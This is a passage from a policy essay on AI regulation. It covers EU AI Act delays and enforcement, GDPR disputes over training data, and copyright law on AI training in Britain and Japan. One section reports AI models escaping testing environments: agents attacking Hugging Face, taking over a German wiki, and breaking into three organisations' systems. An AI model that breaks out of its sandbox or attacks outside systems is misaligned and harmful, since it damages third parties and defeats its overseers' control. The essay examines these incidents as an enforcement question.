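
Preparation could also help in other ways. In *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* (Sharma), the founder of Move78 International argues that many AI suppliers outside Europe will get their first serious questions about the Act from customers. A bank that buys credit-scoring software may demand evidence of testing in 2026, whatever the law requires. Banks welcomed the delay, but from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot, according to Clancy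 (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

Some companies praised the result. A regional director at the security firm Check Point said it closed a gap that had caused "real uncertainty", in ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’*. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's wider campaign against red tape, which they commonly found too slow, costly and complicated. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who had argued that the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). If the duties themselves were the main problem, a later date only postpones it.

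### A reward for launching early

Soares (2026) explains in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the high-risk duties do not apply to a system on the market before the new date unless its maker significantly modifies it. A later cut-off applies to systems meant for public authorities. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of hiring software, which "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if a company markets it before 2 December 2027.

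Suppose Larkfield finishes a new product in autumn 2027 and the Act would require €3 million of testing. Larkfield could avoid this expense by starting sales in November instead of January. In 2029, it could earn another €2 million by improving the product, but the change would count as a significant modification and trigger the €3 million of testing. Larkfield would lose €1 million on the improvement, so it would keep selling the older version. Because "significant" is open to interpretation, a cautious company might also avoid smaller updates that the law would allow without testing.

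This incentive comes from the cost of the duties and a clear, fixed date. The original Act created it too, and the delay gave companies 16 more months to act on it. The politicians and campaigners whom Soares interviewed predicted a rush to market without evidence that one had begun. A researcher could test the prediction by counting launches of high-risk products before and after December 2027.

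The amendment also introduced an ambiguous rule. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against them. Providers had about four months to decide what this standard required. Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe had criticised earlier drafts for leaving a similar threshold unclear, and for making the ban depend on consent, which a provider can hardly verify without collecting more personal data.

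### The AI Office begins to enforce

The dates for general-purpose models did not change. Since August 2025 providers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, although they had until August 2027 for models already on the market. Until August 2026 the Commission could only ask for cooperation. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos, its model capable of hacking, with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier's reply that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began. Anthropic did offer the cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members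 of European Commission's AI Office*.

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Providers of the most capable models must also manage risks of large-scale harm, including AI that acts outside human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with $500 million in sales, the maximum fine is $15 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

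The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Until then, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in Europe, had found the Office "very cooperative". His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that the Office expected providers to have used the year to draft their documents, appoint a European representative and either sign the code of practice or find another way to comply. Providers that had treated the rule as unenforced because there was no penalty now had to produce a year's paperwork in a hurry.

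On 11 September Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This was fair for general-purpose models but misleading for Larkfield, which had no high-risk duties to meet for another 15 months. National authorities enforce many of the other rules, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their contact points, which were due in August 2025, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

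### Do the rules cover a model in testing?

The Office's first hard case concerned models that escaped during tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. In October the Commission asked both companies about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

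The Act favours the companies in two ways, because it exempts research and because its duties to manage systemic risk apply only once a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the Commission's thinking who argue that the incidents might show that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

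Both companies were fairly open with the Commission despite this doubt. They told it about the incidents before making them public, officials said in Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai. OpenAI later filed a formal incident report about agents that had taken over a German wiki. Reporting is an easy way to comply cautiously, because a report takes little effort and silence could be expensive if the duty applies. It also has limits, since outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered what the agents had done to the wiki.

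In November the Commission asked for more details, including how many incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their safeguards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter that urged the EU to use every available measure, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. By early December Bloomberg was reporting that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after the powers began, no enforcement decision had shown developers how the Commission interprets the research exemption.

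### Who signed the code

The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. TechBriefly reported in the summer of 2025 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to it and Meta had refused. The Commission's first list, in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The large Chinese developers were not on it. Google and Mistral had signed within weeks of asking for a multi-year delay. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright provisions.

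Doubt alone doesn't easily explain the refusals. A company unsure what the Act means should find the code attractive, because it shows how the Commission will judge compliance. Like Larkfield's thorough testing, the code offers safety but imposes a burden, and Meta's objection that it went beyond the Act suggests Meta found that burden too great. xAI's partial signature is clearer evidence, since a company that accepts one chapter and rejects the others has weighed what each requires.

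More than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content by the end of July 2026. Signatory counts are weak evidence of whether it is clearer than the code for general-purpose models, because far more companies generate content with AI than train those models.

### Training on personal data

The GDPR, not the AI Act, governs whether developers may train models on personal data, and regulators answered that question differently.

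At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT, had not informed the people concerned and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy but kept it running in the rest of the EU, where the same regulation applied and no other authority had issued such an order. The service returned after four weeks with clearer notices, a form for objecting to training and a question about age.

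In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. OpenAI had changed its product almost three years before that ruling, so the Garante's earlier order had a lasting effect even though the fine was annulled. If OpenAI had waited for the court to rule, it would have lost its Italian users for most of that time.

In spring 2024 Meta told European users that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts. It relied on "legitimate interests", the legal basis that had been rejected for its advertising. The privacy group noyb complained to 11 national authorities. On 14 June, before any regulator had ordered it to stop, Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which was also acting for the other authorities. Meta protested that it had briefed the regulators since March and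 had taken account of their comments.

The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position. The Board's opinion of December 2024 allows developers to rely on legitimate interests if the interest is lawful, the training is necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. It added that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, and that unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful too. The opinion removed the fear that legitimate interests could never justify training, but each national authority still had to apply the three tests case by case, and a developer that failed them might lose the model as well as pay a fine.

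In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training its AI on users' public posts on 27 May. It had added clearer notices, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period and measures to remove identifying details. The Irish regulator noted these improvements and let Meta go ahead under supervision. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency order against the plan, and the Hamburg data protection authority began its own urgent proceedings. On 23 May the court refused the order. It provisionally accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that users could protect themselves by objecting or by making their posts private. The Hamburg authority then dropped its case.

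The law's wording did not change during the 11-month delay, but the Board's interpretation and some of Meta's safeguards did. Those safeguards cost little for a company of Meta's size, so doubt about how regulators would apply the law explains the pause better than the cost of complying does. Some of that doubt remained even after Meta had satisfied its lead regulator, since it still had to defend itself in a German court four days before the delay ended.

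Testing for bias creates a conflict between the AI Act and the GDPR. Larkfield cannot check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently without data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data under strict conditions. The 2026 amendment extends the exception to other AI systems and models, provided that other data would not suffice, nobody passes the data on, and the company deletes it once it has corrected the bias. Otherwise the amendment leaves the GDPR intact. In November 2025 the Commission had suggested wider changes that could make it easier to train on personal data, according to the trade publication Capacity.

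### Products that reached Europe late

Well-known cases cannot show how often companies withhold AI products, because companies choose which delays to publicise. A proper count would need launch dates by country for a complete set of products, including small ones. The table lists prominent cases and the reason the company or regulator gave for each.

| Product | Law cited | Delay in the EU | What changed before release |
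|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | GDPR | About two months in 2023 | Google answered the Irish regulator's questions and added notices and controls |
| Meta's AI assistant | GDPR | About nine months from the June 2024 pause | Meta launched a text-only version, without training on EU users' data |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | "Unpredictable" regulation, reportedly the GDPR | Still excluded in the April 2025 licence | No release to EU developers by then |
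| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Digital Markets Act | About five months, to March 2025 | No announced exemption; Apple added several European languages |

Bard is the simplest case. Google opened the chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 and planned a European launch in June. The Irish regulator said Google had not yet given it enough information, including an assessment of the risks to personal data. Google provided more, promised to report back after three months and launched Bard in Europe in July. The regulator had asked for specific documents, so the delay came more from the time compliance took than from doubt about the law. It also suggests that a short delay need not harm a large company, since Google could have avoided this one by preparing the documents earlier.

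Apple's delay is a better test because Apple released the same features in the same countries on a different device. The Digital Markets Act requires designated platforms to let rivals' products work with theirs. The Commission had designated Apple's operating systems for iPhones and iPads, but not the one for Macs. Apple said in June 2024 that the law's interoperability demands could force it to weaken privacy and security, and it withheld the AI features from iPhones in the EU. Mac owners there could use them from October 2024. The GDPR and the AI Act cannot explain this difference, since both apply equally to Macs and iPhones.

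The comparison shows which law was behind the delay, but not why Apple chose to wait. Apple might have been unsure how much it had to open to rivals, unwilling to bear the cost of doing so, or keen to show Europeans what they were missing because of the law. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the delay as an admission that Apple expected the features to shut out competitors. Apple released them on iPhones in March 2025 without any announced exemption, which weakens the claim that legal risk alone had made a release impossible. Part of the delay may have been due to ordinary engineering work, since the same update added support for French, German, Italian and Spanish.

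In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of regulation there. It still planned to release them in Britain, where the data protection law was almost identical and the basic cost of following it was similar, but the regulators were different. This supports Meta's claim that the obstacle was doubt about how regulators would act, which the Irish regulator's pause a month earlier also suggests.

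The evidence also fits a bargaining explanation, in which Meta withheld Llama models from Europe to put pressure on officials over the rules it blamed. Meta gave the models away, so it lost little direct revenue by excluding Europeans, and most of the harm fell on European developers who could not build on them. In September 2024, days before it released the first of these models, Meta joined Spotify, Ericsson and others in an open letter that asked regulators for quick and clear decisions on training with European data.

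Meta's later conduct gives reason to discount some of what it said about withholding its assistant from Europe. In June 2024 Meta argued that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience", and so could not launch the assistant. In March 2025 it launched an assistant there, two months before it began training on Europeans' posts. The regulator's request had blocked the training, but Meta itself chose to keep the assistant out of Europe in the meantime.

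## Case: copyright and AI training in Britain and Japan

The EU rules that Apple and Meta complained about applied to products sold in Europe, so a company could avoid them only by staying out of that market. Copyright law generally applies where the copying happens, so a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another whose law would have forbidden the training. Copyright is therefore where official signals should be most likely to make developers relocate. Britain has a strict law that ministers have repeatedly proposed to relax, and Japan has a permissive law that many people thought was even more permissive.

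### Britain's changing plans

To train a model, a developer usually copies billions of texts or images. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who makes such copies in Britain needs the copyright owner's permission unless an exception applies. Since 2014, one exception has covered text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, but only for non-commercial research.

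In June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office announced a plan to extend Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining to any purpose, including commercial AI training, without letting copyright owners opt out. Musicians and publishers objected, and in February 2023 a minister, George Freeman, told MPs that the government would not go ahead. Officials then tried to broker a voluntary code between AI companies and owners, but in February 2024 the government conceded that the two sides could not agree.

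A new government tried again in December 2024, proposing an exception for any purpose that owners could opt their works out of with a machine-readable notice, much as they can in the EU. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records 11,520 responses to the consultation. Only 3% supported the proposal, while 81% wanted developers to buy licences in every case and 10% wanted no change. Many respondents copied template letters, so these figures partly measure how well campaigners had organised. But several AI developers also disliked the plan, because they expected so many owners to opt out that training in Britain would remain harder than training elsewhere.

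In March 2026 the British government dropped its preference for the opt-out without choosing a replacement, and said it would not change the law until it was confident of the results. A week earlier the House of Lords had rejected any commercial exception, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*. The law firm Simmons & Simmons counted five years of consultation in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026).

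The statute stayed the same throughout. A developer that trained a model in Britain in autumn 2022 because it trusted the announced plan would have had no defence once ministers dropped the plan. Many copyright owners told the government that the law had little or no ambiguity and that their problem was enforcing it. Developers disputed the scope of some exceptions, but the larger doubt, as with Colorado's AI Act, was how long the rule would last.

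Uncertainty about future copyright rules could also hold back licensing. A developer that might be able to use a photo library for free next year has a reason not to pay for it now. The Society of Authors complained that the consultation itself was creating uncertainty and hurting the market for its members' work.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023. Stability, a British company, had released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Getty said Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the model.

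Stability asked the court to throw out the training claim, arguing that all the computing had taken place abroad. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, refused. She considered the company's base in Britain and its many British employees, some of whom might have used the cloud servers (DLA Piper, 2025). She also thought that Stability's documents might reveal more about where the training happened.

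Getty had inferred that the training took place in Britain because Stability was a British company with British developers, according to Bird & Bird's *Stability AI defeats Getty Images' copyright claims*, an account by Stability's own lawyers. The High Court of Justice's November 2025 judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, describes a much more scattered operation. Researchers in Germany had designed the first version of the model, and Stability gave them access over the internet to a group of Amazon servers outside Britain. The training images came from a list of web addresses compiled by a non-profit organisation in Hamburg.

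Getty dropped the training claim in June 2025, near the end of the trial, and accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain. The judge made no finding about where the training took place because Stability had not asked for one. In December she dismissed the claim but insisted that her order explain that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could say the court had decided the issue (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The case therefore left open how far staff in London can direct copying on a foreign server without infringing British copyright.

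Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the finished model. British law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy" while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad can qualify if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion qualified because Stability had copied photographs to produce the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

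The judge accepted part of this argument. She held that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, so a file in cloud storage could be one. But she also held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. In an earlier case, a computer memory chip had counted as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second in which it held a video game's data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's photographs, as Getty accepted, so the claim failed.

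Getty won only a few narrow findings about trade marks, because some early versions of the model had produced pictures with its watermark.

The ruling would not protect every model trained abroad. A Munich court took a model's ability to reproduce song lyrics as proof that it had memorised them, and a British claimant with similar evidence might succeed where Getty failed.

In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal, calling the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model a new and important question on which reasonable lawyers could differ. Hogan Lovells's case tracker lists the appeal as pending. A win for Getty would affect developers differently depending on how they distribute their models. The judge found that downloading the model to a British computer counted as importing it, but using it through a website run from foreign servers did not. A developer could therefore stop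 offering downloads in Britain and keep selling access online.

Training abroad can protect a developer from British copyright claims, unless an appeal court disagrees. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Britain's strict law gives owners more rights on paper but encourages developers to train where owners cannot enforce those rights. Getty can still sue where the training took place and has a parallel case in California, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

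### Why the servers were abroad

Foreign servers helped Stability in court, but there is little evidence that it chose them for that reason. It rented computing power from Amazon partly to offer it to academic researchers, and the first researchers to use it for Stable Diffusion worked in Germany. In internal messages in June 2022, its staff discussed the legal risk, predicted "a ton of noise" about copyrighted data, and considered removing watermarked pictures or using only public-domain works. The messages the judge cited on this point were about which pictures to use rather than where to put the servers.

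Stability's choice of where to train did not follow the government's signals either. In November 2022, while the government still planned a broad exception, the company released a version of Stable Diffusion that it had trained from scratch, and it released others after ministers dropped the plan. Stability says it trained all of them abroad. This is weak evidence about the effect of the law, because a planned exception protects a developer much less than an actual one.

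Evidence about the whole industry is also ambiguous. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment, reports that officials knew of no leading general-purpose model trained in a British data centre. British companies' share of the world's notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to about 3% in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025. Stricter copyright law cannot explain the fall, because the only relevant change in those years, the research exception, loosened the law. The old restrictions may have become more of an obstacle as developers needed far more data. But they also needed far more computing power and electricity, and the government names both as possible causes.

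In the consultation, large AI companies said they trained their general-purpose models outside Britain, usually in the United States. Developers have cited British copyright law as a barrier, but they were also asking the government to relax it. In a survey of start-ups, about a third said they were considering relocation. More than 25% cited funding and access to a larger market, while just over 10% cited regulation, which covers much more than copyright.

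American copyright law is not clearly safer for developers, who rely there on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case. Copyright owners have brought more than 70 cases over AI, and one court ruled against Anthropic over its use of pirated books. Developers still chose to train in America, where they might owe nothing, rather than in Britain, where they could be sure that they needed licences. The cost of complying therefore seems to have mattered more to them than legal doubt.

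A hypothetical example shows why copyright costs are hard to separate from other costs. A developer can train a model for £100 million in the United States, with a 20% chance of having to pay copyright owners £50 million, so its expected cost is £110 million. In Britain, more expensive electricity raises the cost of training to £120 million, and copyright licences add £30 million.

| British reform | Cost in Britain | Cost in the United States | Where the developer trains |
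|---|---|---|---|
| None | £150 million | £110 million | United States |
| Copyright exception only | £120 million | £110 million | United States |
| Cheaper electricity only | £130 million | £110 million | United States |
| Both | £100 million | £110 million | Britain |

If Britain made only one of these reforms, the developer would stay in America, and an observer might wrongly conclude that neither copyright nor electricity mattered. The developer could also truthfully tell the government that British copyright law was an obstacle.

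Many British start-ups fine-tune models that others have built, which means training them further on a smaller, specialised collection such as medical records or legal texts. The government thinks start-ups are less able than larger developers to do this work abroad, since they may lack the money or the legal advice. A law meant to restrain the largest developers may therefore burden these start-ups most, even though they had no part in the original copying. The government admits that it has little evidence of how large the burden would be.

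### Japan's exception and the minister's remarks

Japan's law is much more permissive. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force in its present form since January 2019, lets people use a work without permission if their purpose is not to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments expressed in" it. Reading a novel normally counts as enjoyment in this sense, but calculating which words tend to follow others does not. The article expressly covers data analysis, commercial or not, and gives copyright owners no general right to opt out. It does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Ueno, in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, traces the exception back to 2009.

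In April 2023 Takashi Kii, an opposition member of parliament, asked Keiko Nagaoka, the minister responsible for culture, how the law applied to AI. By Kii's account, Nagaoka confirmed that developers could analyse works for profit, and even works taken from illegal sites. Some English-language websites later reported that Japan would not enforce copyright on data used for AI training.

This made an explanation of the law sound like the non-enforcement assurances over TikTok. But Japanese copyright owners can sue for themselves, so no minister could have waived their claims. Nagaoka also could not change the statute or bind the courts by answering a question in parliament.

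Supporters of the AI industry nevertheless held up the statement as an example for other countries, according to the creative-industry site Creative First. WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* attributes the nickname "machine learning paradise" to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

### The agency's narrower reading

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, part of the ministry that Nagaoka led, began working on guidance in July 2023. It wanted to clear up doubts about AI without waiting for court rulings to accumulate, according to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*. An expert committee published a draft in January 2024 and revised it after considering nearly 25,000 comments, as National Law Review's *Japan's New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024) reports. The final version came out on 15 March.

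The guidance confirmed that article 30-4 can cover ordinary AI training. It also identified uses that the article does not cover. The following list combines the British government's summary with an excerpt from the agency's training material published by AXIES, a Japanese association of universities:

- further training that deliberately makes a model produce material similar to the works it learned from
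- retrieving existing works to generate material similar to them
- copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for AI training
- collecting material that its owner has restricted by technical means, such as an instruction file that tells web crawlers to keep out

The last restriction gives copyright owners something close to an opt-out, which the article lacks. The guidance also warned that a developer that knowingly collects training data from pirate sites may be held responsible if its model later produces infringing material. This differs greatly from the 2023 reports but does not directly contradict the minister, because copying for analysis could be lawful in itself and still count against a developer whose model reproduced the pirated works.

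The agency's guidance narrowed the popular understanding of the law, but the law's text stayed the same. A developer that had read article 30-4 closely would have known that it did not allow unreasonable harm to copyright owners, though not where officials would draw the line. A developer that had relied on the headlines would have had to check its data sources and perhaps retrain its models. The guidance is not binding, so Japanese courts may draw the line elsewhere.

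### What developers did in Japan

Some of the best-known AI companies opened offices in Tokyo, but the dates give little reason to think that the minister's remarks attracted them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 10 April 2023 and spoke of opening an office there, two weeks before Nagaoka answered Kii. OpenAI opened it in April 2024, a month after the agency published its narrower guidance. Anthropic followed in October 2025. The founders of Sakana AI, a developer started in Tokyo in 2023, had already worked for Google in the city, so its location is weak evidence that the law attracted it.

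OpenAI also chose London for its first office outside the United States, announcing the decision in June 2023, four months after the British government withdrew its plan for a broad exception. A company that opens offices in countries with strict and permissive copyright laws is probably choosing locations for their customers and skilled staff. An office's location is also weak evidence of where training happens, since its employees may sell subscriptions or do research on servers in another country.

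A permissive copyright law does not appear to be enough to make a country a leading location for AI training. Japan has had such a law since 2019, and Singapore's exception covers commercial training and has no opt-out, yet the British government still names the United States and China as its examples of where developers train general-purpose models. The law may still matter, because Japan might have hosted even less training without it.

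Researchers have found that countries with flexible copyright laws tend to have more AI investment and more research spending by technology firms. UK Government officials cite several such findings, including one from a technology trade association, and warn that the association's figures do not imply causation. Governments that already have a large technology industry may relax copyright because the industry asks them to. Japan passed its statute well before the current wave of investment, but OpenAI was already interested in Tokyo before the remarks that made the statute famous.

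### The request to OpenAI over Sora

Japan tolerated AI training, but not everything a trained model could produce. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released a new version of Sora, its video generator, along with an app for sharing the videos. Users quickly filled the app with clips of characters resembling those in Japanese animation and games. At first OpenAI left it largely to copyright owners to object.

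On 3 October Altman promised owners more control over how people could use their characters and specifically praised Japan's creative output. Later that month Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for intellectual property strategy, disclosed that the government had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright and called manga and animation "irreplaceable treasures". A trade body for Japanese publishers and studios then asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission.

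OpenAI had announced its change before Kiuchi made the request public, and American film studios and talent agencies were also complaining, so it is hard to say the request caused the change. The government's request carried no penalty, but OpenAI had an office and customers in Tokyo, so it had reasons to take the request seriously.

The request was consistent with article 30-4, which lets developers copy works for analysis but does not let users publish imitations of them. A developer that took the 2023 reports as permission for its whole product would have confused copying with publishing. Moving its servers would not have solved the problem either, because Japanese copyright owners were objecting to videos that people could watch in Japan.

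### Moving servers and moving companies

A developer can change the copyright law that applies to its training by renting servers in another country, without moving its engineers. Stability's German collaborators, for example, needed only an internet connection. To move the company itself, a developer would have to persuade its staff to emigrate, obtain visas and perhaps lose people to competitors, and it would gain little legal protection if its servers were already abroad. This helps explain why Britain has companies and employees who develop leading models but no known training of those models in its data centres.

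Keeping the staff in Britain still carries some legal risk. Stability's British base helped Getty maintain its training claim for almost two and a half years. A cautious developer would therefore keep good records of where each training run took place, which costs far less than moving its engineers.

Governments can close this route by regulating the sale of a model as well as its training. Under one option in the British consultation, any model offered in Britain would have had to comply with British copyright law, wherever it was trained. A developer could not have avoided that law by renting foreign servers, and would have had to buy licences or leave the market, like the firm in the earlier worked example. The government feared that some developers would delay or withdraw their models, and decided in March 2026 not to pursue the option for now. It pointed to Meta's decision to withhold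 a Llama model from the EU, but also noted that leading developers had not left the EU over its rules on disclosing training data.
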